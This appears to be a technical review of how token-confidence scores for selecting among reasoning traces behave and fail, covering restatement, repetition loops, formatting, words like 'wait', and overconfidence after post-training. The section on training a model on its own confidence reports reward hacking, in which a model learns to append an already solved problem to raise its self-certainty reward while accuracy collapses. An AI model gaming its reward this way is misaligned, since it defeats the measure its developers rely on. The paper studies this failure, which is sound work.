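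However, earlier steps can raise confidence in a later step without any logical connection between them. A step that only copies an earlier line is much easier to predict when that line is visible, so the subtraction would give high scores to copying as well as to valid inference.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the contrastive version of self-certainty scored 39.1%, against 38.7% for the ordinary version. The largest gain was 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Nearly all of it came from Phi, which rose from 21.7% to 25.8%, or from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Llama's score didn't change, and Qwen answered one more question correctly. The contrastive versions of mean log-probability and entropy each gained a little under one point.

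Kim and Kim also compared the two scores on shuffled traces and with the small scoring model.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary self-certainty | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled sentences | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.5B scoring model | 36.5% | 35.1% |

The paper reports that the disruptions lowered accuracy by 0.17 and 1.44 points, and takes this as evidence that the contrastive score is sensitive to broken reasoning. But those numbers are the differences in accuracy between the contrastive score and ordinary self-certainty, the score it was meant to improve on. The disruptions lowered the contrastive score's own accuracy by 1.0 and 4.0 points, compared with 0.5 and 2.2 for self-certainty. The contrastive score does therefore appear more sensitive, but it is also less accurate than self-certainty under both disruptions. Across the 15 combinations of benchmark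 and condition, it is more accurate in five, less accurate in nine and tied in one.

Its advantage on the original traces is also uncertain. In the table that varies $\alpha$, Qwen's accuracy is highest without the subtraction, at 51.8%, and is 51.1% at $\alpha = 0.5$. The benchmark results for what should be the same $\alpha = 0.5$ setting average 52.1%. That one-point difference is larger than the overall gain of 0.4 points.

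### One early mistake in a quadratic equation

Kim and Kim's conclusion conflicts with Kang and colleagues' argument that an early mistake lowers confidence in later steps. If that argument is right, self-certainty is affected by how steps connect.

In the quadratic example behind the argument, the task is to find the difference between the x-coordinates of two points on the curve $y = \log_2 x$ whose midpoint is $(6, 2)$. Both traces continue from the same correct working, which reduces the problem to $x^2 - 12x + 16 = 0$. One trace wrongly factors the left side as $(x-4)(x-4)$, which equals $x^2 - 8x + 16$, and gets $x = 4$. The other uses the quadratic formula and correctly gets $x = 6 \pm 2\sqrt{5}$.

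| Self-certainty | Incorrect trace | Correct trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 14.85 | 17.53 | 2.68 |
| Step 1 | 14.98 | 16.92 | 1.94 |
| Step 2 | 13.91 | 17.01 | 3.10 |
| Average | 14.49 | 17.02 | 2.53 |

The gap between the traces grows from 1.94 in the first step to 3.10 in the second, as expected if the claim is true. However, the incorrect trace's second step follows validly from its first. Negative perplexity slightly favours the incorrect trace in both steps.

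But the gap is already 2.68 at the first token, before either trace has made a mistake. The incorrect trace opens with "We can factor" and the correct one with "This is a quadratic equation". Both continue from the same text, so the model's distribution for the first token is the same in each, and self-certainty computed from it would be too. The formula in the conference version of the paper scores each token by the model's distribution for the token after it. If the scores were computed that way, the first row compares how predictable the next word was after "We" with how predictable it was after "This".

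That is a difference in local wording, and it is larger than the average gap between the two traces. Kang and colleagues see it as a strength because self-certainty identifies the correct reasoning within the first few tokens. An equally good explanation is that "This" has fewer likely continuations than "We" in this position, whatever method the trace uses later.

The second steps also differ in content. The correct trace restates the coefficients and substitutes them into a standard formula, while the incorrect one solves $x - 4 = 0$. Part of the difference in confidence could come from how predictable each kind of text is. We can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of the wording in this example because we don't have a version of the same text with the mistake corrected.

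Kang and colleagues also prove that if a training step makes an already likely token slightly more likely, it raises self-certainty at that position. They offer this as a reason to trust the score, since training raises the probability of the tokens that developers want. The same result implies that text resembling the training data should score well. If the training data contain many fluent, correct solutions, a fluent incorrect solution may score well too.

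### The quality of the most confident reasoning

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on final answers, so it can't show whether the selected reasoning is sound. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, measured the quality of reasoning in the traces a model is most confident about. They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks, and sampled 16 traces per problem at temperature 0.7.

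Their confidence score averages the probabilities of the least likely 10% of a trace's tokens. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, that means the 100 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, wherever they occur. For each model and benchmark, they ranked the traces from all problems together, divided the top half into five bands, and drew 50 traces from each band. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then graded each trace from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

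- faithfulness, or freedom from contradictions and hidden shortcuts
- coherence, or logical flow from step to step
- utility, or whether each step calculates correctly and helps the solution
- factuality, or whether the trace sticks to the facts of the problem

The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, of the most confident 10% of traces.

| Model | Reasoning quality, top 50% by confidence | Reasoning quality, top 10% |
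|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 |

Keeping only the most confident traces raised the average reasoning score for the two DeepSeek models and lowered it for Phi-4-Reasoning. Among the most confident 10% of traces, Phi-4-Reasoning had slightly more correct final answers than the larger DeepSeek model, 79.3% against 77.1%, but its reasoning score was 18.8 points lower. Pathak and colleagues found that many of its confident traces contained a short correct solution followed by repeated text, which raised the confidence score and lowered the reasoning score. Phi-4-Reasoning scored only 33.4 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but averaged 77.0 on the other five benchmarks.

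The improvement in the DeepSeek models is weaker evidence that high confidence indicates good reasoning, because the ranking pooled traces from different problems and could have favoured easy ones. Pathak and colleagues checked for this and found that 22.3% of the top traces came from problems the model solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts, and 16.4% from problems it solved every time. The top traces therefore did not come only from easy problems, but the ranking still did not compare traces within the same problem.

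A comparison closer to actual selection is between the reasoning in a model's single most confident trace and in a random one. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain in reasoning quality from choosing the most confident trace had a correlation of 0.49 with the Filtered Reasoning Score, or 0.31 after controlling for length, vocabulary and repetition. Some correlation is built in, because both measures rise when the most confident traces have good grades. Neither correlation measures how often choosing the most confident trace improves the reasoning.

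GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answer while grading, so it may have graded reasoning that led to a wrong answer more harshly. In a check with 500 samples and ten human annotators, its grades were within one point of the human grades 78% of the time, on a five-point scale. It also gave nearly the same ranking for faithfulness, coherence and utility, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The grades therefore can't be used to distinguish a missing link between two steps from a miscalculation within one, even though coherence is the quality closest to Kim and Kim's question.

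## Restatement, repetition, formatting and reflective words

Repeated text raised Phi-4-Reasoning's confidence scores without improving its solutions. Other reasoning traces also contain text that adds no reasoning, such as a restated question, an equation copied from one line to the next, a summary of the argument or a templated answer. Most of this text is easy to predict, so it usually raises a confidence score. Words such as "wait" tend to lower the score, even when the model is about to correct a mistake.

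### Restating an argument

Suppose a trace has 400 tokens of reasoning with a mean log-probability of −0.30. The model then goes through the same argument again in 200 tokens, with a mean of −0.05 because it is mostly copying. The mean for the whole trace is now

$$\frac{400 \times (-0.30) + 200 \times (-0.05)}{600} = \frac{-130}{600} = -0.217$$

Restatement improves the trace's mean log-probability without changing its argument. Best-of-N selection by mean would pick a rival trace with a mean of −0.25 over the original, but would pick the longer version over the rival. Just over 100 tokens of restatement would be enough to change the winner, whether or not the argument was correct. The summed log-probability gets worse, falling from −120 to −130.

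This trace is shorter than DeepConf's usual window, so its lowest group confidence and tail confidence would rise with the mean. In longer traces, the three measures can change by different amounts. The next table uses an invented trace of 4,000 reasoning tokens, each with a confidence of 14, and adds 2,000 predictable tokens, each with a confidence of 19.

| Trace | Mean | Lowest group | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
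| Reasoning only | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Predictable text at the start | 15.7 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Predictable text at the end | 15.7 | 14.0 | 18.9 |

When the restatement comes last, it affects tail confidence the most, because it fills 2,000 of the 2,048 tokens that score covers. It doesn't raise the lowest group confidence, because adding text at the end doesn't change any earlier window.

A restatement can raise the lowest group confidence by splitting a stretch of low-confidence tokens. If a stretch of 2,048 tokens with confidence 12 has reasoning with confidence 14 on both sides, the lowest group confidence is 12. If the restatement comes in the middle of that stretch, no window contains more than half of the low-confidence tokens, and the lowest group confidence rises to 13.

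Bottom-10% group confidence can rise even when the restatement comes at the end of the trace. The original trace has 1,953 windows and the trace with the restatement has 3,953, so the lowest tenth grows from about 195 windows to 395 and may include some with higher confidence. Pathak and colleagues' score, which averages the least likely 10% of tokens, can rise in the same way, which may explain why repeated text raised it for Phi-4-Reasoning.

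### Why copied text is easy to predict

Language models had trouble with repetition long before they were trained to reason. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. This happened with most of the phrases tested, including randomly sampled ones. The model generally gave high scores to well-formed text, but the highest-scoring long texts were often generic and repetitive. Best-of-N selection also favors the highest-scoring text.

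Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect with a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and compared each token's probability with its probability in the first copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

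The results for random sentences show that a model can be highly confident when it copies something meaningless. Repetition raised a sentence's probability faster when the sentence was more probable to begin with, so repeating a fluent mistake may increase confidence more than repeating an awkward one.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of finding the same words earlier in the text and copying whatever came next. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, instead emphasise the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and in the output, and reduced the output's repetition by making the model ignore some repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from documents, reviews this research and says that repetition has no single root cause.

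Xu and colleagues tested exact copies. A reworded summary should be less predictable because the model has more choices of wording, although it still copies names and numbers. GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model are also very small by current standards and had no reasoning training, so the Phi-4-Reasoning traces are more direct evidence that repetition can raise a reasoning model's confidence.

### Traces with no final answer

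Some traces repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Level 4 problems in MATH, then compared the scores of correct responses, incorrect responses and responses with no final answer. Negative perplexity gave disproportionately high scores to those with no final answer. They say these responses often resulted from repetition, stopping early or reasoning for too long.

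The unanswered responses had lower self-certainty scores than the correct ones, which is an advantage over perplexity. But the comparison puts all unanswered responses in one group, so it doesn't show what self-certainty scores repetitive loops get.

Even rare loops can make best-of-N selection worse as N grows if they get the highest scores. Suppose 2% of the traces for a problem are loops and a loop always outscores a normal trace. The chance of selecting a loop rises from about 8% with 4 traces to 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar pattern, in which text quality improved as perplexity fell, then dropped sharply.

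Checking for a final answer removes these traces. Kang and colleagues applied such a check in the tests where only self-certainty kept improving with more traces, so perplexity's weakness there must have another cause as well. The check doesn't remove traces that reach an answer and then repeat themselves, as Phi-4-Reasoning's traces did.

The problems in those tests came from a recent set called LiveBench-Math. On the same problems, they also plotted each confidence measure against response length in characters. Longer responses tended to score higher on every measure except self-certainty, which was nearly unrelated to length. They concluded that a model couldn't raise its self-certainty just by writing longer, meaningless reasoning.

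The plot doesn't establish this, because it compares different responses, apparently pooled across questions. Hard questions may get long, low-confidence answers while padding raises confidence, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would add text to a fixed trace and measure the change in its score. Reinforcement learning comes close to this test, because a model can learn to write whatever text raises its score.

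### Training a model on its own confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a way to inflate self-certainty, and all three researchers who introduced the measure worked on the study. It used self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO training. In the basic set-up, the model writes seven responses to each problem, and training makes the responses with above-average self-certainty for the group more likely. No step checks whether the answers are right.

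The experiment compared two ways of computing the reward. One always used the original model to score the responses, and the other used the current version of the model being trained. With the fixed scorer, the model learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer. Self-certainty rose, responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. This looks like the dilution example in practice, with an easy problem in place of a restatement.

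The updating scorer avoided this collapse, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it prevents such exploitation, but their experiments with larger models suggest a weaker conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar behavior before any training: it solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. With the original training settings, this behavior became more common even though the scorer was updating. Training became stable after they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per problem.

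The 7B model is also relevant to ordinary selection because it appended unrelated problems without being rewarded for doing so. Best-of-N selection could favour such traces if the added text is easy to predict.

Other confidence rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Responses shrank and accuracy collapsed |
| Mean log-probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses became too long and accuracy fell |
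| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The model repeated one character, whatever the prompt |
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaked, then declined as responses got longer |
| Self-certainty, updating scorer | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy rose and stayed near its peak |

The log-probability results match the arithmetic, because a sum rewards stopping early and a mean rewards adding predictable text. In the entropy run with the smaller model, repetition had an advantage from the start because the untrained model already wrote many repetitive responses.

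Self-certainty was more robust than the other rewards, and the stable run raised the 3B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with correct answers as the reward. Responses also became longer than with ordinary GRPO. Zhao and colleagues interpret the extra length as more detailed reasoning, and the accuracy gains suggest that it wasn't all padding.

Training tests a confidence score more harshly than selection does, because training can make a rare high-scoring pattern common, while a selection rule can only choose among the traces a model already writes. The fixed-scorer run shows that self-certainty can be inflated, but not how often this happens in ordinary samples.

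### Markup and templates

Formatting also makes some tokens predictable. In LaTeX, a markup language used for mathematics, every opening brace needs a closing one, and the token after `\boxed` is almost certainly an opening brace. Programming languages have similar rules for brackets, indentation and keywords. When the prompt gives a template, the model can copy its field names.

Choices within the format can still be uncertain, such as whether to start an equation or which number to put in it. But by the time the model writes the boxed answer, it has often already stated the number and only has to copy it.

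Formatting tokens affect an average in the same way as restatement. Adding 100 formatting tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.01 to the 400-token trace raises its overall mean from −0.30 to −0.242. A trace in plain prose could therefore rank below an equally good one in LaTeX, though the ranking might not change much if every trace for a problem contained the same proportion of formatting tokens.

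A template of fixed length also favours short traces, because it makes up a larger share of them. Suppose every trace ends with a 300-token write-up at a token confidence of 20, after reasoning at 14. The mean confidence is 16.0 for a trace with 600 tokens of reasoning and 14.5 for one with 3,000, so the shorter trace scores higher even though the confidence of the reasoning is the same in both. Reasoning models often finish with a short write-up. Mallappa left the write-up out when studying the spectrum of the confidence signal, but included it when computing the selection scores, as DeepConf does.

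Kang and colleagues' example about the price of 16 glasses shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of formatting. The prompt required all the reasoning to go inside a JSON template, a structured text format with named fields. The incorrect response did this. The correct response first set out seven steps under headings, with some of the arithmetic in LaTeX, then summarised them inside the template. It had the higher self-certainty, but it also contained more formatting and a full restatement.

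A researcher with the saved token scores could check how much the restatement contributed to the average confidence by comparing the average for the whole trace with the average up to the end of step seven, before the restatement.

This one pair of responses can't show whether formatting helps or harms selection in general. To find out, researchers would need to compute confidence separately for markup, numbers and ordinary words across many traces, then check whether within-problem AUROC changes when the markup is excluded. Formatting could carry useful information, since a model that has lost track of a problem may also fail to follow the requested format.

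### "Wait" and other reflective words

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "alternatively" when they go back over their work. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* measured average confidence around these reflection words. Confidence dropped at the word to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean on MATH500 and 1.0 below on GSM8K. It recovered over about 50 tokens.

The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, so a single dip can't be used to tell whether the final answer is right. Reflection words were slightly more frequent in incorrect traces. On MATH500, incorrect traces had 6.7 per 1,000 tokens and correct ones had 5.8. On GSM8K, the figures were 7.7 and 6.9. The MATH500 difference is borderline, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 1.8.

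These differences should have little effect on mean confidence. If confidence recovers linearly over 50 tokens, an extra 0.9 reflection words per 1,000 tokens would lower the mean by about 0.03 of the standard deviation between tokens. Several reflection words close together could lower a window average by much more, which fits Fu and colleagues' description of confidence dropping where such words cluster.

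Althoubi counted hedging words, including "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500. As noted under trace length, the count predicted errors well, but no longer did so after he controlled for length. Longer responses contain more words of every kind and are wrong more often.

When Althoubi divided the count by response length, the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611. The rate of hedging was therefore still somewhat associated with errors, in the same direction as Mallappa's frequencies. But Althoubi pooled responses to different problems, so difficulty could explain the association.

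*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability a model gives to different words as the first token after each paragraph break. The table shows the averages for two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B stands for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| First word | R1-32B, correct | R1-32B, incorrect | QwQ-32B, correct | QwQ-32B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.40% | 25.75% | Not listed | Not listed |
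| Alternatively | 3.74% | 8.98% | 7.81% | 17.75% |
| Therefore | 4.14% | 1.60% | 7.58% | 3.59% |
| The | 5.02% | 3.14% | 5.49% | 8.54% |

In both R1-32B and QwQ-32B, "alternatively" was more likely in incorrect traces and "therefore" in correct ones. But "the" was more likely in correct traces from R1-32B and in incorrect traces from QwQ-32B. The words that predicted errors changed more with the training method than with model size, so a list made for one model may not work for another. These comparisons also pool traces from different problems, so "alternatively" may be more likely in incorrect traces simply because harder problems prompt more reconsideration.

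### When a correction lowers the score

A trace can get a lower confidence score because it corrects its own mistake. Suppose a trace about Henry's bike trip calculates 60 − 20 = 40 and stops after 100 tokens, with an average confidence of 15. A second trace begins the same way but continues, "Wait, there is another stop at mile 45." The next 50 tokens average 13, and 50 more at 15 reach the correct answer, 25. The second trace's mean confidence is 14.5, lower than the first's, so best-of-N selection would return the wrong answer, 40.

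Early stopping can do more damage because it may end a trace during the correction, before confidence recovers, excluding it from the vote. One "wait" wouldn't lower a 2,048-token average enough to trigger a stop, but a long passage of doubt and reworking could.

Some reflection seems to come just before progress. Hwang and colleagues cut traces short at many points and measured the probability that the model would give the correct answer from each. This probability often jumped suddenly, and many uses of "wait" came shortly before the jump. After the jump, the model used the word mostly to check an answer it had already found. Both uses may lower confidence, although the checking may add little to the solution.

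The timing doesn't prove that writing "wait" causes the improvement. Hwang and colleagues also blocked the words they had linked to incorrect traces. Average accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. It rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1-32B, a model trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples.

The falls in accuracy suggest that words associated with errors can still help a model reason, but the experiment is weaker evidence about "wait" in particular. The words listed for QwQ-32B didn't include "wait" but did include "the" and "in", so blocking them may have disrupted ordinary writing. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so if each benchmark counts equally, one more or fewer correct answer there changes the average by 1.1 points. Blocking a word also changes the trace, whereas a selection rule only chooses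 among finished traces.

Hwang and colleagues also tested selection, using 32 traces for each AIME 2024 problem. They scored each trace by adding up the probabilities of words linked to correct traces and subtracting those of words linked to incorrect ones, then discarded the lowest-scoring 20% before voting. Accuracy for R1-32B was 60.0%, the same as with majority voting. It rose from 63.3% to 70.0% for QwQ-32B (two problems) and from 53.3% to 56.7% for s1.1-32B (one problem).

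Penalising these words didn't lower overall accuracy in this test, although it may have removed some successful corrections. The gains are small, and the word lists appear to come from the same benchmarks, including AIME 2024, so results on new problems could be worse.

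## Post-training and confidence in an answer already settled

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after finding it, and the words they use when checking depend on their post-training. Post-training can also change how much probability a model assigns to its answers, and many researchers worry that it makes models overconfident. Whether overconfidence affects the choice among traces depends on where it enters the calculation.

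### When overconfidence changes the selected answer

Suppose five traces answer a question, and their scores are well-calibrated probabilities. Post-training then makes the model overconfident, replacing each score with its square root.

| Final answer | Calibrated scores | Sum | Overconfident scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80, 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.89, 0.84 | 1.73 |
| 40 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.71, 0.67, 0.63 | 2.01 |

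Taking square roots raises every score but keeps the traces in the same order. Best-of-N selection still picks the first trace, and a filter that keeps the top 40% of traces still keeps both that answer 25. But the confidence-weighted vote switches from 25 to 40, because the weights are now more equal and the three votes for 40 outweigh the two for 25. A rule that discards traces scoring below 0.6 also fails, since it keeps two traces before the change and all five after it.

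DeepConf's early stopping mostly avoids this problem, because it sets the threshold from warm-up traces for the same problem. If post-training raised all the scores in the same way, the threshold would rise with them. A threshold carried over from another model, such as the default of 17 in the published code, would not adjust.

But post-training changes the distribution at each position, before any averaging, so it can change the order of the traces. Suppose the model has only two possible tokens at each position, and post-training acts like halving the temperature. A token that had probability $p$ before post-training then has probability $p^2 / (p^2 + (1-p)^2)$.

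| Trace | Token probabilities | Mean log-probability | After sharpening | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.70 | −0.357 | 0.845, 0.845 | −0.169 |
| B | 0.95, 0.55 | −0.325 | 0.997, 0.599 | −0.258 |

Sharpening moves trace A's score from below trace B's to above it. Both of A's tokens gained a lot. B's first token was already near 1 and had little room to rise, while its second was close to a toss-up and stayed that way.

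Token confidence is less sensitive to this kind of sharpening. When one token dominates, halving the temperature roughly doubles the gap in log-probability between that token and each alternative, so token confidence roughly doubles too. For the two peaked distributions in the earlier four-token example, it rises from 3.46 to 6.86 and from 7.79 to 15.52. Doubling every value wouldn't change how traces rank by average confidence. But the flat distribution rises only from 1.51 to 1.81, so traces with many uncertain positions could still change rank. Post-training also changes which tokens a model prefers, which no single temperature can represent.

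### Why post-training can make a model overconfident

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early findings on calibration before and after post-training. Confidence measures based on token probabilities can be well calibrated in pre-trained models, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, leaves them poorly calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training objective not being a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which a model does best by giving its true probabilities. Two standard references on the subject are Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023).

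A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose option A is right 70% of the time in situations the model can't tell apart, option B is right the other 30%, and the model gives A probability $p$. Pre-training rewards the logarithm of the probability given to whatever came next, so the expected reward is

$$0.7 \log p + 0.3 \log (1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a correct answer has an expected reward of

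$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model does best by always answering A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. Training usually stops well short of this extreme. If it got there, the damage would go beyond calibration, because every answer would have a probability of 1 and the score could no longer rank anything.

Post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary words as well as to answers. R1-32B, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B are reasoning models that were all trained from Qwen2.5-32B, so the differences between their token probabilities come from later training. Hwang and colleagues say s1.1-32B is strongly similar to R1-32B because it learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Their word lists only partly support this. Of the five words most associated with errors in s1.1-32B, four are also on R1-32B's list. Of the five most associated with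 correct answers, s1.1-32B shares two with R1-32B and four with QwQ-32B.

### Confidence that a model states in words

Providers of closed models often hide token probabilities, so many researchers who study reasoning models ask the model how confident it is instead. Mei and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question-answering benchmarks. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when allowed to reason more.

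Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their six reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The two results are compatible, since a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than its counterpart. The findings on further reasoning are harder to reconcile. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as a trace went on, whereas Mei and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made overconfidence worse. However, the first finding compares points within one trace, and the second compares separate runs with different budgets.

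Neither finding necessarily holds for token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token probabilities with the confidence that models state. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks without reasoning first. Each then rated its confidence on a labelled scale and, in a separate step, decided whether to give its answer to a user or abstain. The probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the stated rating. The rating was better at predicting whether the model would abstain.

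Kumaran then removed from the stated rating the part that the option probability could predict, and vice versa. The remainder of the stated rating had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, while the remainder of the option probability had 0.69. A model that overstates its confidence in words may therefore still have useful token probabilities. But each model gave only one answer per question, so these AUROCs compare answers to different questions.

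### Reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers too

Models can become more confident after reasoning even without reasoning training. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind DeepConf) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. It compared the probability each model gave its chosen option when answering immediately and when answering after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability for every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones.

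Calibration error rose for five of the seven models. For Llama-3.1-8B it went from 0.11 to 0.28, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.13 to 0.11. Reasoning also changed which answers the models gave, so Fu, Conde and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions where a model chose the same option under both prompts. Accuracy on those questions is identical under the two prompts, and only the probabilities can differ. Calibration error then rose for all seven models, including GPT-4o, from 0.07 to 0.09.

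Confidence can rise more for wrong answers than for right ones without making the ranking worse. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of a typical right answer from 0.95 to 0.99 and that of a typical wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.90. The wrong answer gains more but still scores lower. In log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, the right answer gains more, 1.65 against 1.35. The right answers had less room to rise on the probability scale. The models were generally still more confident when right. The study reports calibration error and the Brier score (a squared-error measure), not AUROC.

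In one of its examples, a model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model wrongly described bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom in its reasoning, but still chose it, which was correct. It gave bradycardia a probability about 10 percentage points higher than it had without reasoning. In another example, the model reasoned coherently but mistakenly and gave a wrong option a probability of 94%, below the 99% or more that usually followed correct reasoning. The probability after reasoning was therefore still somewhat informative in that case, though two hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

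### Answers settled before the model writes them

A model that has written "60 − 20 = 40 miles" for Henry's bike trip can assign a probability close to 1 to the 40 in its final answer, even though the calculation left out a stop. That probability depends on everything already written, including the mistake.

The model's overall probability of giving answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the traces it might write:

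$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(a \mid t, x)$$

Here $t$ is the reasoning before the final answer. If each piece of reasoning fully settles its answer, $P(a \mid t, x)$ is close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the uncertainty is about which reasoning the model will write. The model could assign a probability of 0.999 to the final answer in each of Henry's ten traces, even though the traces reach four different answers. Its uncertainty would then be visible from counting the answers, but not from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

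In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna measured answer-token confidence when traces disagree. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times, with reasoning that averaged 602 tokens. The confidence measure was a margin, the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote minus that of the most likely other option letter. Bahuguna looked at dissenting samples, whose answers differed from the most common one for their question.

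Bahuguna fixed the test in advance and ran it once, on 69 questions not used in the exploratory analysis. The second version of the paper gave a median margin of 20.52 nats (units of natural logarithm) for dissenting samples. That calculation left out samples for which only a lower bound on the margin was available, because the provider's list of the five most likely tokens contained fewer than two option letters. The third version includes them and gives a median of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. At least 75.5% of dissenting samples had a margin above 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to one.

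The most common answer was often wrong, so a dissenting answer could be right. Bahuguna therefore also compared correct and incorrect samples directly, across all 198 questions.

| Comparison | Correct minus incorrect, share above 10 nats | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples pooled | +5.9 points | +1.6 to +9.9 |
| Within the same question | −1.4 points | −5.0 to +2.2 |

When all questions were pooled, correct samples were slightly more likely to have a large margin. Within a question, the margin had no detectable link to correctness, at least at this cutoff. The comparison treats a 20-nat margin the same as an 11-nat margin, so it could miss a weaker relation, and Bahuguna notes that a rule using only extreme margins might still help. The result also comes from one small model with no reasoning training. It is evidence that ordinary step-by-step prompting is enough to produce near-certain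 answer tokens, but it doesn't show when in the trace the answer was settled.

Kumaran found similar saturation in reasoning models and tried to avoid it by measuring earlier. Kumaran cut each finished trace at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and recorded the probability of each option. On hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, this was too early for Gemini 3 Flash, which often hadn't yet settled on an answer. Only about 9% of the distributions were saturated, by Kumaran's measure, and the AUROC was about 0.52. After the full trace, 71% were saturated and the AUROC was 0.58. The score therefore still carried some information when most distributions were nearly certain, but that information was weak and again came from comparing different questions.

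### A negative weight for the answer's log-probability

Althoubi found a reversal that looks like a stronger effect: when he switched reasoning on, a more certain answer token became a sign of error. This result comes from a linear selector he fitted to predict correctness on MATH-500 from six signals: agreement between traces, a probe of the model's activations, trace length, a count of hedging words, the entropy at the answer tokens, and the log-probability of the answer. The table gives the weights on the answer's log-probability. All the signals are standardised, so the sizes of the weights are comparable within each fit.

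| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.176 | +0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.379 | −0.080 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | −0.101 | |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | −0.249 | |
| Gemma-3-12B | | +0.298 |
| Gemma-3-27B | | +0.211 |

Switching reasoning on changes the sign of the coefficient for Qwen3-8B, with the same model weights. For Qwen3-32B, the coefficient is negative in both modes and shrinks when reasoning is off. Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model. He suggests that after reasoning, the log-probability reflects how firmly the trace committed to its answer, and that firm commitment is a bad sign on problems the model gets wrong.

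But a negative weight in a model with six signals doesn't mean that the signal predicts error by itself. Suppose agreement has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness, the answer's log-probability has one of 0.3, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. In a linear regression on these two standardised signals, the weight on log-probability is

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.7^2} = -0.24$$

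In this example, answers with higher log-probability are correct more often. Log-probability still gets a negative weight because, among answers with the same level of agreement, those with higher log-probability are correct less often.

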